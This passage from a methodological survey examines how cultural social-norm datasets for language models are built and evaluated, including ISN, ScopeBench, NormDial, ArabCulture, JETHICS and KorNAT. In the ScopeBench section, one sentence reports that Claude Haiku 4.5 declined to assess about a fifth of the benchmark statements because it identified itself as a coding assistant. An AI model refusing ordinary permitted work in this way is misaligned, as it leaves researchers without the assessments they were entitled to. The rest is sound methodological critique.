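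Collecting 40 ratings per record for ISN would require 67,960 judgements, about 13 times as many as three reviewers make when each labels every record once. Ratings of appropriateness also capture only part of a norm. Eriksson and colleagues say that these ratings concern ideas about how one should behave, not what people do, what they expect of others or how they punish offenders. The ratings therefore keep approval separate from frequency, but they leave frequency unmeasured. An average can also hide disagreement, since a mean of 4.5 may come from a population that is mildly indifferent or from one split between strong approval and strong disapproval.

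Recording the share of people who choose each label preserves such divisions. If 60% label a behaviour "normal" and 40% label it "taboo", a majority vote would record only "normal". But estimating these shares precisely takes many people. Three reviewers can only produce shares in thirds, and even with 50 reviewers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

A cheaper version asks one person to estimate the share. Social Chemistry 101 asked annotators what portion of people would agree with a rule, with answers from under 1% to over 90%. The question is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation, since it asks about other people's views. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined the 400 rules that each had estimates from 50 annotators. Agreement was −0.032 on a standard measure where 0 means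 chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Many of these rules came from online confessions and advice columns, so they were probably more contentious than table manners. Still, most rules in the dataset have only one annotator, and a single estimate carries little information.

The sensible compromise for a corpus of ISN's size is to ask two short questions about every record and use the large panel only for a sample. Forty ratings for each of the 100 most disputed records would require 4,000 judgements, which is manageable.

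### ISN's scope label

For the scope label, ISN's reviewers marked a norm as specific to Iran if its main label would change outside the country, and as general if it would not. By this rule 44.1% of the records, or about 749, are specific. In the earlier notation, a norm is specific if

f_Iran(a, e, p) ≠ f_elsewhere(a, e, p)

"Elsewhere" is ambiguous, so the right scope for a norm depends on which country the reviewer has in mind. The team's prompt for generating norms includes the example of drinking alcohol openly in a restaurant, labelled "taboo". That label would change in Italy but not in Saudi Arabia.

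Reviewers therefore have to know other societies besides their own. ISN's three reviewers were Iranian students living abroad, which gave each of them at least one other country to compare with Iran, but nobody can compare Iran with the whole world from experience. Saffari and colleagues acknowledge that norms marked as specific may exist in other countries and that the comparison may not capture global variation. The scope label is best read as the reviewers' belief about which norms are specific to Iran, so it is less reliable than their judgement of the Iranian norms themselves.

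The figure of 44.1% also depends on the number of labels. Suppose that Iranians rated eating in the street at 5 on a ten-point scale and Germans rated it at 7. With three labels, both might call it "normal", and the norm would count as general. On a finer scale, their labels would differ, and the norm would count as culture-specific. If the team had used only two labels, fewer norms would have had different labels in different countries.

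It seems more accurate to treat scope as a matter of degree. In their survey of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that the relative appropriateness of behaviours is similar across societies, even though the overall level of permissiveness varies. For any society in such a survey, a researcher could calculate how unusual a norm is:

distinctiveness = (the society's mean rating − the mean over all societies) / the standard deviation across societies

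A value near zero would mark a norm as ordinary, and a large positive or negative value would mark the society as unusually lenient or strict. This replaces the reviewer's guess about other countries with answers from people who live there. The method works only for behaviours that the survey includes, and the survey would leave out most distinctive Iranian customs.

### How ScopeBench separates universal from specific norms

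Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *SCOPEBENCH*, a benchmark about the scope of norms. Its 3,323 norms comprise 975 universal ones and 2,348 specific ones from 49 countries. They define a universal norm, such as the ban on torture, as one that governs everybody's behaviour regardless of background. A specific norm holds within one community, and imposing it on outsiders is an error. Their example is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice.

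The specific norms came from existing corpora and a new survey that asked people in the 49 countries for rules that outsiders might not know. Researchers with native-level familiarity with each culture then reviewed the norms. This is a better basis than ISN's for claiming that a norm holds in a particular place, but it still doesn't show that the norm is absent elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues describe their 975 universal norms as based on international human-rights texts and cross-cultural ethics standards. Only 176 come from human-rights instruments such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while 100 come from medical ethics and 52 from theories of values. The other 647, about two thirds, come from benchmarks for AI safety and ethics, including 156 from Social Chemistry 101. That dataset's annotators all lived in the United States, so a rule's appearance in it is weak evidence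 that the rule applies to everyone.

Three reviewers saw each of 4,345 candidate norms with its proposed scope and said whether they agreed. The team kept the norms that at least two reviewers confirmed. All three reviewers confirmed 97.4% of the norms in the final benchmark, but they were agreeing with a proposed answer, which is easier than finding one.

In a separate, more informative check, two annotators labelled 100 norms, half of each kind, from the text alone. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78. If each called about half the norms universal, they agreed on roughly 89 of the 100. However, these norms came from the final benchmark, after the team had already discarded the most ambiguous candidates.

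Many of the discarded norms concerned hospitality, respect for family or religious food rules, where a widespread value takes a local form. Liang and colleagues consider leaving them out a strength, and it does make the two groups cleaner. A corpus about Iran could hardly do the same, since respect for elders and the duties of guests are exactly what it needs to cover. (ScopeBench has only four norms from Iran, against 388 from Indonesia.)

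### What 21 models got wrong

Liang and colleagues distinguish three errors:

- Scope inflation: treating a specific norm as binding on everyone.
- Scope deflation: treating a universal norm as the custom of one culture.
- Scope displacement: assigning a specific norm to the wrong culture.

They looked for these errors in four tasks. In the classification task, the model classified a norm as universal or specific. In the multiple-choice task, it chose among four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". For a specific norm, the four countries were its source, another country from the same region and two from other regions. In the yes-or-no task, the model was given the same four countries one at a time and answered whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture.

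The last task was closer to a conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each containing one of the three errors, and the tested model had to say whether the statement was accurate. GPT-5.5 then judged the reply. It counted a reply as "harmful" if the model accepted the error, or noticed it but gave other incorrect guidance. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the 21 models:

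| Task | Inflation | Deflation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.1–7.6% | 0.2–70.0% | – |
| Multiple choice | 1.7–12.9% | 1.2–22.1% | 12.0–31.6% |
| Yes or no for each country | 3.0–33.0% | 0.0–1.8% | 34.1–77.6% |
| Harmful replies to false statements | 1.8–17.1% | 44.3–86.5% | 41.2–70.9% |

In the yes-or-no task, displacement means the model answered "no" for the norm's own country. Even the best model did this for about a third of the specific norms.

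The most common error changed with the form of the question. GPT-4.1 labelled 70.0% of the universal norms as specific in the classification task but tied only 0.2% of them to a country in the yes-or-no task. Llama 4 Maverick inflated 3.1% of specific norms when classifying them and 33.0% when asked about countries separately. Scope errors measured with a single type of question may therefore reflect the form of the question as much as the model.

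Models that classified norms more accurately were no better at noticing false statements. The correlation between classification accuracy and the rate of harmful replies was 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero. The six best classifiers, all at least 97% accurate, gave harmful replies to 40–42% of the statements, while GPT-4.1, the worst classifier, did so for 38.3%. Rates ranged from 29.0% for o3-mini to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined to assess about a fifth of the statements because it identified itself as a coding assistant. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

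Using GPT-5.5 as the judge does not seem to have distorted the ranking. Its verdicts agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.72, and two judges from other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order.

The high deflation rates are harder to interpret. To create these statements, GPT-5.5 presented a universal norm as if it came from one culture or was unique to it. If it wrote something like "In Danish culture, torture is considered wrong", the sentence would be true but could misleadingly imply that other cultures differ. A model that called it accurate would have failed to detect that implication, which is a less serious error than denying that torture is wrong elsewhere.

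ScopeBench also confuses what people do with what they ought to do. By its formal definition, no culture exempts anyone from a universal norm, but the prompt for the classification task defined such a norm as one that "applies broadly across most human societies". The Universal Declaration includes the freedom to change one's religion, which many societies do not respect. A model could reasonably label this norm universal under the formal definition but not under the prompt's wording. The two annotators, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.78, followed guidelines that matched the prompts, so their agreement does not show which meaning the labels have.

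### Norms that several societies share

ScopeBench treats "universal" and "specific" as the only two possibilities, which leaves out norms shared by some cultures but not all. Its own example is such a norm, since people in Japan, as in China, avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice because it recalls a funeral. If the yes-or-no task offers Japan as the second country from the region, a model that answers "yes" for both China and Japan is marked as committing scope inflation, even though it is right about Japan and its answers don't imply that the norm holds worldwide.

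The displacement statements have the same weakness. They attribute one country's norm to another country in the same region, where people are most likely to share it. If they do, the statement meant to be false is largely true.

The results are consistent with this explanation. In the yes-or-no task, all 21 models accepted the country from the same region more often than either of the two distant ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have only rough knowledge of cultural geography, but real overlap between neighbours would produce the same pattern. Human annotators also picked the neighbour more often in the multiple-choice task, for 8% of the norms compared with 4% for a distant country. Only people from the neighbouring countries could tell which answers were errors and which reflected norms the countries share.

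ISN's rule is somewhat looser, because a "general" norm need not hold everywhere. But it also has no separate label for norms shared by only some cultures. Iranians share many Nowruz customs with Afghans and Tajiks, and a reviewer who marks these customs as specific puts them in the same group as customs found only in Iran.

A list of countries would describe such norms better than a choice between two labels. For each comparison country, the record would show whether the label stays the same, changes or remains unchecked. The label for a custom confined to Iran would change in every country listed, while the label for a Nowruz custom would change only in some. With five comparison countries and one reviewer from each, ISN would need 8,495 further judgements. A team that can't collect that many could at least have its reviewers name the countries they were thinking of. "Specific" would then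 mean "different from Italy" or "different from Turkey", which someone who knows that country could check.

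## Generating candidate norms with a language model

A language model generated the candidate norms for both Iranian corpora. This is quick and cheap, but reviewers can label only the norms they are given, so the wording of a few prompts strongly influences which parts of Iranian life they see.

### How the ISN team prompted Claude

Saffari and colleagues compared ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Claude before choosing a model. Two experts read 100 generated samples and found Claude's the most attuned to Iranian culture. The comparison was informal, and the 2024 paper gives no scores and does not name the versions of Gemini and Claude. If each model supplied a third of the samples, an estimate such as "half of this model's norms are specific to Iran" would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the comparison could reliably detect only large differences between the models.

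The prompt was in English and had five parts:

- the task, which was to generate a dataset of Iranian social norms with four columns (norm, environment, context and label)
- a description of each column and a definition of each label
- a list of about 40 environments, in Farsi
- a request for 20 norms in Farsi, one per line
- three examples

Two native speakers supplied the three examples, one for each label. The examples describe a woman wearing a headscarf in the street, friends openly drinking alcohol in a restaurant, and a couple embracing in a park.

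To get more varied output, the team made three versions of the prompt, each with one extra instruction. In the first, they asked for "expected" norms, including common ones that may not be good. In the second, they asked for norms that would surprise people from other countries, and in the third, for norms whose label changes with the environment. At 20 norms per request, generating the 2,100 candidates took at least 105 requests. Reviewers later removed some candidates and added others.

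### What the prompts do to the sample

The list of environments steers the output towards Iran by including the traditional bazaar, the mosque, Yalda night (the winter solstice) and the ta'zieh, a religious passion play. Without the list, the model would probably have produced more settings like offices and restaurants. Claude and the reviewers were not limited to the list, since ISN has 197 environments, but the list does have gaps. It includes a national park, the desert, the mountains and the seaside, but not the home. "Family party" covers some domestic manners, though a norm about whether a son may smoke in front of his father has no obvious place.

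The examples in a prompt also strongly affect what the model produces, as Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) warn in *NORMDIAL*, a project on Chinese and American norms. All three of the Iranian examples concern public morality, and Iranian law regulates both headscarves and alcohol. A model that imitates them will produce more norms about dress, drink and physical affection. Models need relatively little help with physical affection, and Eriksson and colleagues found them much weaker on ordinary behaviour, such as talking or reading a newspaper. Examples about pouring tea or ending a phone call would have directed Claude towards norms that are harder to find in print.

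Asking for surprising norms tilts the corpus towards the exotic. Whether a norm is surprising depends on who hears it, and the prompt does not specify an audience. Foreigners in Claude's training text are probably Western travellers more often than Turks or Afghans, so the model is likely to offer norms that guidebooks mention. This instruction also affects the scope labels. ISN's reviewers marked 44.1% of the records as specific to Iran, but one of the three prompts had asked for norms that outsiders would not expect. The figure would have been higher with more prompts of that kind.

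The instruction about changing labels produces the contrasting records that a good test needs. It also makes Iranian norms look more dependent on place than they are, because it favours acts whose label varies over acts that Iranians judge the same way everywhere.

The instruction to include common norms that "may not be good" corrects a different tendency. Asked simply for a country's norms, a chatbot tends to list virtues, such as respecting elders and welcoming guests. But because this prompt asked only for "expected" norms, it also raised their share. For a corpus built from three prompts,

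share of "expected" = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where *w* is the proportion of candidates from each prompt and *s* is the share of "expected" norms among them. Suppose that the prompts supplied equal numbers, that everything from the first was "expected", and that the other two yielded 30% each. The total would be (100 + 30 + 30) / 3, or about 53%. Without the first prompt it would be 30%. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the 51.5% in PSN, and it shows how much depends on the number of times a team runs each prompt.

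The label shares therefore do not describe Iranian life, and better prompts would not change this, because norms have no natural units to count. "Do not eat in a library" can be counted as one taboo, or as thirty if it is divided by type of food.

The language of the prompt makes a smaller difference. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the languages of 16 societies. The average correlation between the models' estimates and the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. Arabic prompts did not help any of the four models reproduce the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, perhaps because a shared language indicates a region more than a specific country. Farsi, which people also speak in Afghanistan and Tajikistan, may have the same limitation.

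### Labels that the team requested and then discarded

For ISN, the team asked Claude to label every norm with one of three values, then discarded the labels and had reviewers label the norms from scratch. Requesting the labels was still useful because it should encourage a model to propose norms of all three kinds, including taboos.

The order of the columns weakens this effect. Language models write from left to right, and the label comes last in each line, so Claude wrote each norm before its label. The label therefore could not directly influence its own norm, although the definitions, examples and earlier lines could. Putting the label column first would let the label steer the norm.

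Discarding the labels keeps the reviewers' judgments independent. PSN's reviewers had assessed each norm together with Claude's label, and a reviewer who is unsure may accept the label given. Machine labels can also be poor. In Li and colleagues' project, ChatGPT marked each turn of a dialogue as following a norm, violating it or being irrelevant to it. When annotators checked 200 dialogues in each language, only 53.6% of the "violated" labels were right in Chinese and 51.2% in English. Many of the wrongly marked turns only led up to the violation. The model dates from 2023 and the task was different, but the results show why a team should check machine labels before keeping them.

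Hiding Claude's labels from the reviewers but keeping them in the file would have been better still. Comparing them with the reviewers' labels would have shown, without extra labeling, where Claude misjudged the norms it had proposed.

### Expanding a small set of expert norms

The ISN team gave Claude three examples and let it generate norms freely, while Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT more guidance. They started with 50 Chinese norms from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data. Experts had written five for each of ten kinds of conversation, such as apologies, greetings and requests. For each kind, the team asked ChatGPT for ten more that were specific to Chinese culture, stated the context where necessary, and included phrases that a Chinese speaker would use.

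Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of the culture then checked whether each norm was correct, belonged in its category, was specific to the culture and was detailed enough. They corrected or removed those that failed, which left 133 Chinese norms. Making a fixed number of requests for each of the ten categories gives even coverage, but only of conversation, so the scheme would not lead a model to norms about dress or food.

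The American norms came from prompting ChatGPT with each Chinese norm and asking it to state the American equivalent or describe how the American norm differed. This makes the two sets easy to compare, but the American set inherits Chinese distinctions. For example, one Chinese norm says that a person of lower status who receives a compliment from a superior should mention their own shortcomings and promise to learn from their seniors. The American version says that a person of lower status should thank the superior graciously. Americans do that, but they would thank a colleague or a neighbour in the same way, so the reference to status adds nothing. The method also left norms that matter in America but have no Chinese counterpart out of the final 134.

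ChatGPT generated ten short scenarios from each norm, expanded them into situations and wrote dialogues in which the speakers followed or broke the norm. These dialogues had a more varied vocabulary than dialogues written directly from the norm. People checked the output of every stage, though in some cases only a sample. Among 218 situations, nearly all the Chinese ones matched their norm, as did 90% of the American ones in which the characters were meant to follow the norm and 74% of those in which they were meant to break it. The team then went through the situations and removed those that strayed from the norm.

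Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, reversed the direction of translation. They added empathy and respect to the ten categories and set a quota of ten "subnorms" per category in each of Korean, Chinese and English, 360 in all. A language model generated the Korean subnorms using South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs and priorities. For Chinese and English, the model adapted NormDial's norms to match the Korean ones in meaning and function. Native speakers or cultural experts checked all 360.

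Survey answers are a better starting point than a model's general associations with Korea, because they come from a national sample of Koreans. But the survey covers values, and a value does not determine a custom. Two societies may both prize respect for authority and still differ over who speaks first at a meeting. The model has to infer the customs from its training text, which can introduce stereotypes. The quota also requires ten norms about thanks and ten about condolences, whether or not Korean life has that many distinct ones. The Chinese set is less distinctively Chinese than it was in NormDial, because each norm now had to correspond to something in Korea.

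Both projects generated far more dialogues than norms. NormGenesis has 10,800 dialogues, or 30 for each subnorm, so the number of dialogues is a poor measure of how much of a culture the dataset covers.

### Deriving norms from conversations

In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 23,000 existing Chinese conversations rather than asking it for norms in the abstract. They prompted it to translate each conversation into English, list the people and their relationships, list the Chinese norms that applied, and describe any violations and their effects. This produced about 66,000 norm descriptions, nearly three per conversation.

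With this method, the topics come from the conversations, so the model is less able to default to the same few subjects. The source of the conversations still affects which topics appear. About 70% of them came from television series, whose plots depend on quarrels and secrets, and the rest came from online forums and chats. A corpus made this way would overrepresent family conflict and contain little about routine situations such as waiting for a bus.

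Many descriptions had nearly the same meaning, so the next step was to group them. A program turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustered descriptions whose embeddings were close together. People with knowledge of the culture picked five to ten related descriptions from a cluster, named the idea they shared and specified where it applied, who had to follow it and what a violation would look like. The program then added similar descriptions, people marked good and bad matches, and the cycle repeated. Together, the final 35 "norm concepts", such as respect for authority, covered 64% of the descriptions.

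That is more than a thousand descriptions per concept. Some of the loss is deliberate, because the concepts are meant to be general, but a team that wants to know how many different norms a model produced should count them after grouping.

### Typical faults and the filters against them

Repetition is built into the procedure. Each request to a model normally starts afresh, without a record of what the model has already written. If a model chose at random from *N* equally likely norms, then *n* draws would contain on average

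N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

different ones. With 2,000 possible norms and 2,100 draws, that is about 1,300, so some 800 candidates would be repeats. Real models favour some norms over others, which makes matters worse, although asking for 20 at a time helps because the model can avoid repeating itself within one answer.

To remove duplicates, *NormSAGE* (2022), an earlier system for finding norms in conversations, compares the embedding of each new norm with those already stored and drops the new norm if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Liang and colleagues merged norms with the same meaning but recorded every source, which preserves the evidence that several people had named the same norm. In a corpus like ISN, a safe similarity filter compares only records with the same environment and person, because "A teacher uses a phone in class" and "a student uses a phone in class" are almost identical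 as text but have opposite labels.

Style can be repetitive too. Hong and colleagues found that characters in Korean dialogues kept nodding, and that friends consoled each other with advice that sounded like a reprimand. To fix this, they had an expert rewrite one scenario and then had the model revise the others in the same style. The average rating for language in Korean rose from 3.6 to 4.9 out of 5, while the rating for fit with the norm rose only from 4.6 to 4.9, so most of the visible faults were in the wording.

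Generic and invented norms are harder to filter. In an example from Pujari and Goldwasser, GPT-3.5 produced both for a conversation in which a mother objects to her son's relationship with a classmate. It first listed the Chinese norm that children should obey their parents, which is broad enough to fit almost any family scene. It then labeled the mother as violating "the cultural norm of respecting children's autonomy and choices in relationships". That norm was not on its list, contradicts the obedience norm and sounds more Western than Chinese.

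One automatic defence is to ask a model whether the norm is true. *NormSAGE* asks "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" and drops candidates with a probability below 0.7. The question treats "correct" and "acceptable" as the same thing, but a norm can be real without being acceptable. A model might reject the rule that an Iranian bride needs her father's consent because it classes the rule as unacceptable, and the corpus would then lose the kind of norm that the ISN team had asked Claude to include. The question also does little to remove stereotypes, since a model that has learned a stereotype from its training text is likely to confirm it.

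Checking a norm against its source is more promising. *NormSAGE* also checks whether the conversation supports the norm. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to expand existing norms into scenarios, then had a model review whether the original norm or scene supported every claim. This catches details the model added but assumes the original norm was right.

Pujari and Goldwasser measured what such filters achieve. Native speakers read 726 norm descriptions and judged 81% of them relevant to their conversation. The team then tried two filters. In self-verification, a model reconsiders its own output. In the multi-agent version, several copies of GPT-4o-mini draw up criteria, test them, score each description and decide whether to keep it. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

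| Filter | Relevant, kept | Relevant, lost | Irrelevant, removed | Irrelevant, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 588 | 0 | 0 | 138 |
| Self-verification | 429 | 159 | 45 | 93 |
| Multi-agent | 537 | 51 | 68 | 70 |

Self-verification discarded more than three good descriptions for every bad one. The multi-agent filter was much better, but it still let through half of the irrelevant descriptions. One published case shows how this can happen. A couple discuss when to go to hospital for the birth of their baby, and the proposed norm is respect for elders. No elder takes part, but the model labeled the norm relevant because the conversation concerned a family, and a further check marked that label as accurate. The native speakers were also judging relevance to the conversation, so a false stereotype about Chinese families could still count as relevant.

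For a corpus that native speakers will review, losing good candidates is the more serious error. A reviewer can delete a false norm in seconds but may never notice that a true one is missing. The same consideration applies to the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues had several models write norms for 483 questions about cultural situations, and a small, fixed model used those norms in its answers. They measured coverage, the share of answers with at least one claim that matched a reference norm, and faithfulness, the average share of an answer's claims that matched:

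| Model that wrote the norms | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on norms | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 72.7% | 43.4% |

The small trained model scores as well as any other on faithfulness, but Opus leads on coverage, which matters more when people will check the list. These scores measure answers to given questions, which is an easier task than listing a country's norms unprompted. A team starting now should therefore repeat the ISN team's comparison using current models and count the correct, distinct norms each one supplies.

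## Collecting norms from native speakers, surveys and existing texts

A language model can only propose norms it learned from its training text, and people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, notes that such cultural knowledge is often widespread in a community but undocumented on the web. To collect it, a team has to ask people in the community or find recordings and documents those people made for other purposes.

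### Paying native speakers to write

The most direct method is to hire people from the culture to write the material. *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025) describes ArabCulture, a dataset written by 26 hired writers, two from each of 13 Arab countries. Each writer had to be a native speaker of Arabic who had lived in the country for at least ten years and whose parents came from there and still lived there. These rules select people with deep roots in the country, but in the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreigners, they exclude most of the population.

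Each writer attended or watched a one-hour workshop and wrote 150 items on set topics from a list of 54 that included weddings, idioms and Ramadan traditions. Each item had a one-sentence premise and three possible endings. All three had to be grammatical and consistent with the premise, but only one could fit the country's customs. Inventing two plausible wrong endings is probably the hardest part, because the writer has to imagine how someone who did not know the custom would behave.

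The team planned 3,900 items. A representative of each country, who was also one of the researchers, sent faulty items back for revision, and 3,606 passed this check. The other writer from the same country then answered each item as a multiple-choice question, and the team discarded the 124 that this colleague got wrong. This test can pass items whose answers the colleague didn't know, because someone guessing among three endings is right a third of the time. If all 124 errors were failed guesses, about 62 other items passed on lucky guesses. Writers could also look up an answer when they were unsure.

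The final 3,482 items are mostly about food, daily activities and holidays, with the fewest on parenting, family relationships and agriculture. Like BLEnD's questions, they suit descriptive norms better than injunctive ones.

Many of the customs are regional. Sadallah and colleagues marked an item as specific to a country only if no annotator thought it could apply in another. They report that 46% of all items are country-specific, but their figures for the individual countries imply about 36%. The share is 75.5% for Yemen and only 5.9% for Jordan, whose neighbours Syria, Palestine and Saudi Arabia are also in the dataset. A native speaker asked to write about one country will therefore include many customs that neighbouring countries share.

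### Letting a model write around a human norm

Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) later turned the ArabCulture items into conversations in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*. A GPT model drafted a short dialogue from each item in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Two native speakers per country, 26 in all, divided the drafts between them, corrected them and rewrote them in the country's dialect. The team barred the speakers from using language models. The dataset contains 3,471 dialogues, each in both varieties, with an average of six turns. The project cost about 10,000 dollars.

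In the drafts, the dialogue often gave away the answer, or the correct reply stood out because it was longer or began with a stock phrase. The team added a stage only after the first quality check, in which annotators had to rewrite the three replies to match in length, tone and structure. Some of the dialect versions still sound translated because the formal Arabic shaped their syntax.

This is a good use of a model, because the norm at the centre of each dialogue came from a person. Gaps in the model's knowledge could make a conversation stilted, but they could not narrow the range of customs. ArabPref, a newer dataset described in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), reverses the order. The paper generates pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours for all 22 countries of the Arab League, then has people refine them. This covers nine more countries,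 but the annotators start from whatever behaviours the generation step produced.

### Contrasting examples from a crowd

With 26 writers, a dataset depends heavily on a few people's habits. A crowdsourcing platform can spread the work over many more. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, used the Japanese platform CrowdWorks to collect 77,896 examples between 2022 and 2024, following the method of an earlier English dataset called ETHICS. Most of the categories come from moral philosophy, but two resemble a norm corpus. One has 19,963 statements of everyday conduct labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the other has 4,940 examples of what a role does or does not require. (An exam invigilator, for instance, should not sing during the exam.)

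For the everyday examples, workers wrote pairs in which one act was clearly wrong and the other clearly acceptable. Each pair had to share either the act or the situation. In a model answer from the guidelines, someone goes to a morgue to laugh at a body in one example and to identify it in the other. The guidelines also told workers to avoid words such as "kill" and "steal", which give the answer away. These instructions make workers think about what exactly is wrong with an act.

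Three or four other workers then judged whether each label was right. The researchers followed the majority and dropped examples on which the vote was split. Agreement was good for everyday conduct (kappa 0.74) and roles (0.78), but kappa was only 0.18 for the question of which of two situations would make a person happier. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low agreement to differences in what people find pleasant, which seems right. This suggests that people know their society's rules better than they know what others enjoy.

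Some of the examples would be hard to collect from people who don't live in Japan. Workers labelled it unacceptable to sing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, or to take a child to a public bath to practise the flutter kick. GPT-4o got both wrong. Other examples, such as leaving a child in a hot car, would have the same label almost anywhere.

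Crowdsourcing of this kind misses norms that people disagree about. Under the guidelines, workers were to give judgements that the people around them would share, and to avoid abortion, the death penalty, euthanasia and other divisive topics. The vote then removed many of the remaining disagreements. An Iranian corpus collected under the same guidelines would probably contain nothing about the headscarf, which was one of the three examples the ISN team gave Claude.

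### Asking a sample of the population

A survey can keep such norms because it records how many people hold each view. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,174 South Koreans on about 4,000 questions, with an average of 219 replies per question. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The questions began with 1,644 keywords, most of them from a year of news articles. The team gave GPT-3.5 a keyword, an article about it and a set of guidelines, and had it write ten questions. Thirty-four workers, all college graduates, revised the drafts, and the seven most diligent checked them again. To catch careless respondents, the team mixed in questions with obvious answers, such as whether the respondent knew every species of grasshopper in the world. They also repeated one question in different words to see whether people contradicted themselves.

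Online panels do not mirror a population. People aged 60 and over made up 11.5% of respondents but 20% of the population the team was trying to represent, so each of their replies had to count for more. The weight for a group is

weight = share of the population / share of the respondents

which gives 0.1996 / 0.1147 ≈ 1.74 for the over-60s as a whole. Lee and colleagues calculated such weights for age and gender combined, and separately for education, region and income, and multiplied them together. This partly corrects the same imbalance twice, since older Koreans are also more likely to have left school early. A woman over 60 with only elementary schooling gets 1.70 for her age and gender and 4.25 for her education, so her reply counts about seven times before the other adjustments.

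A model's score on a question is the share of Koreans who gave the same answer. If 40% agree, a model that picks "agree" scores 0.40. A model that always chose the most popular of the five answers would get the maximum average score, which is only 0.45 because Koreans are divided on many of the questions. Merging the two degrees of agreement into one answer, and the two degrees of disagreement into another, raises the maximum to 0.63.

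The team puts the margin of error at about 5.5 percentage points. That figure applies to an answer chosen by a fifth of respondents. For an answer chosen by half of them, 219 replies give a margin of 6.8 points, and uneven weights widen it further. The estimate is still far more precise than one based on three or four voters.

As a source of norms, though, the questions have two drawbacks. First, they come from the news, so they are about public controversies, such as whether the authorities should publish the movements of monkeypox patients, as they had done for people with Covid-19. Journalists have little reason to report how Koreans pour a drink for an older colleague, so news keywords will not lead to that norm. Second, respondents gave their own opinions, while Bicchieri's definition is about what they think other people expect. Both problems come from the choice and wording of the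 questions, so a team could keep the sampling and scoring but ask about manners instead.

### Advice on the radio

People also discuss norms without a researcher prompting them. On *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme that began in 2003, listeners send in personal dilemmas and a panel, usually of three guests, discusses what they should do. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) turns 347 episodes into a dataset of 3,023 dilemmas with the panel's advice. The topics include noisy neighbours, shared flats, cycling etiquette and name changes.

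The process had several steps:

- A speech recognition program tuned for Danish transcribed the audio.
- Another program separated the speakers.
- Language models found where each dilemma began, using the one-sentence summaries published with the episodes.
- GPT-5 mini wrote out the dilemma in full from that part of the transcript.
- A further model listed the actions that the guests recommended or advised against.

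In manual checks, the third step found the right place 97% of the time, and 1.3% of the written-out dilemmas contained invented details. The researchers checked the transcription on only five ten-minute excerpts.

Each dilemma has on average 6.7 recommended actions and 1.4 that the panel advised against. The data combine a situation, an action and a verdict, much like a norm record, and the situations are more detailed than any in ISN. In one, a mother writes that her partner, Finn, still sees his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. She does not object to the contact, since she is in touch with her own ex, but the secrecy bothers her.

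Advice is not quite the same as a norm, however. A panel may advise against a confrontation because it would be unwise, even if nobody would disapprove of it. Some of the most useful information is also in the letter rather than in the panel's advice. This listener assumes that people may stay on good terms with a former partner, which people in some other societies would dispute. Because the panel shares this assumption, the dataset's list of recommended actions would not normally include it.

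The choice of cases and guests is another limit. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the editors may prefer entertaining dilemmas to ordinary ones, and that guests, who include celebrities and politicians, may avoid controversial opinions on air. Listeners also have little reason to write in about problems with obvious answers, so the programme mostly covers cases where norms are unclear or conflict with one another. These cases are good for testing a model's judgement, but they leave out the basic rules a newcomer to Denmark would need first.

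### A national curriculum

School curricula have the opposite bias, towards what a state considers settled and important. In *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) started from South Korea's social studies curriculum for elementary, middle and high schools. They extracted 357 pairs, each consisting of a learning objective and its achievement standard, and kept 158 that were specific to Korea.

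One language model turned each of these into a question, and another checked whether the question reflected the objective and asked for revisions, up to five times. One of the researchers, who grew up in Korea and went to school there, corrected the results. The expansion from 158 objectives to the final dataset is mostly multiplication. Each question has three phrasings, and each phrasing has three Korean variants and three translations, which makes 2,844 questions. Four models then answered every question at three levels of difficulty:

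158 × 3 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 34,128 question-answer pairs

Each objective therefore has 216 pairs. The curriculum supplied only the topics. Four language models wrote the answers, so an error about Korea that all four shared would appear in every set.

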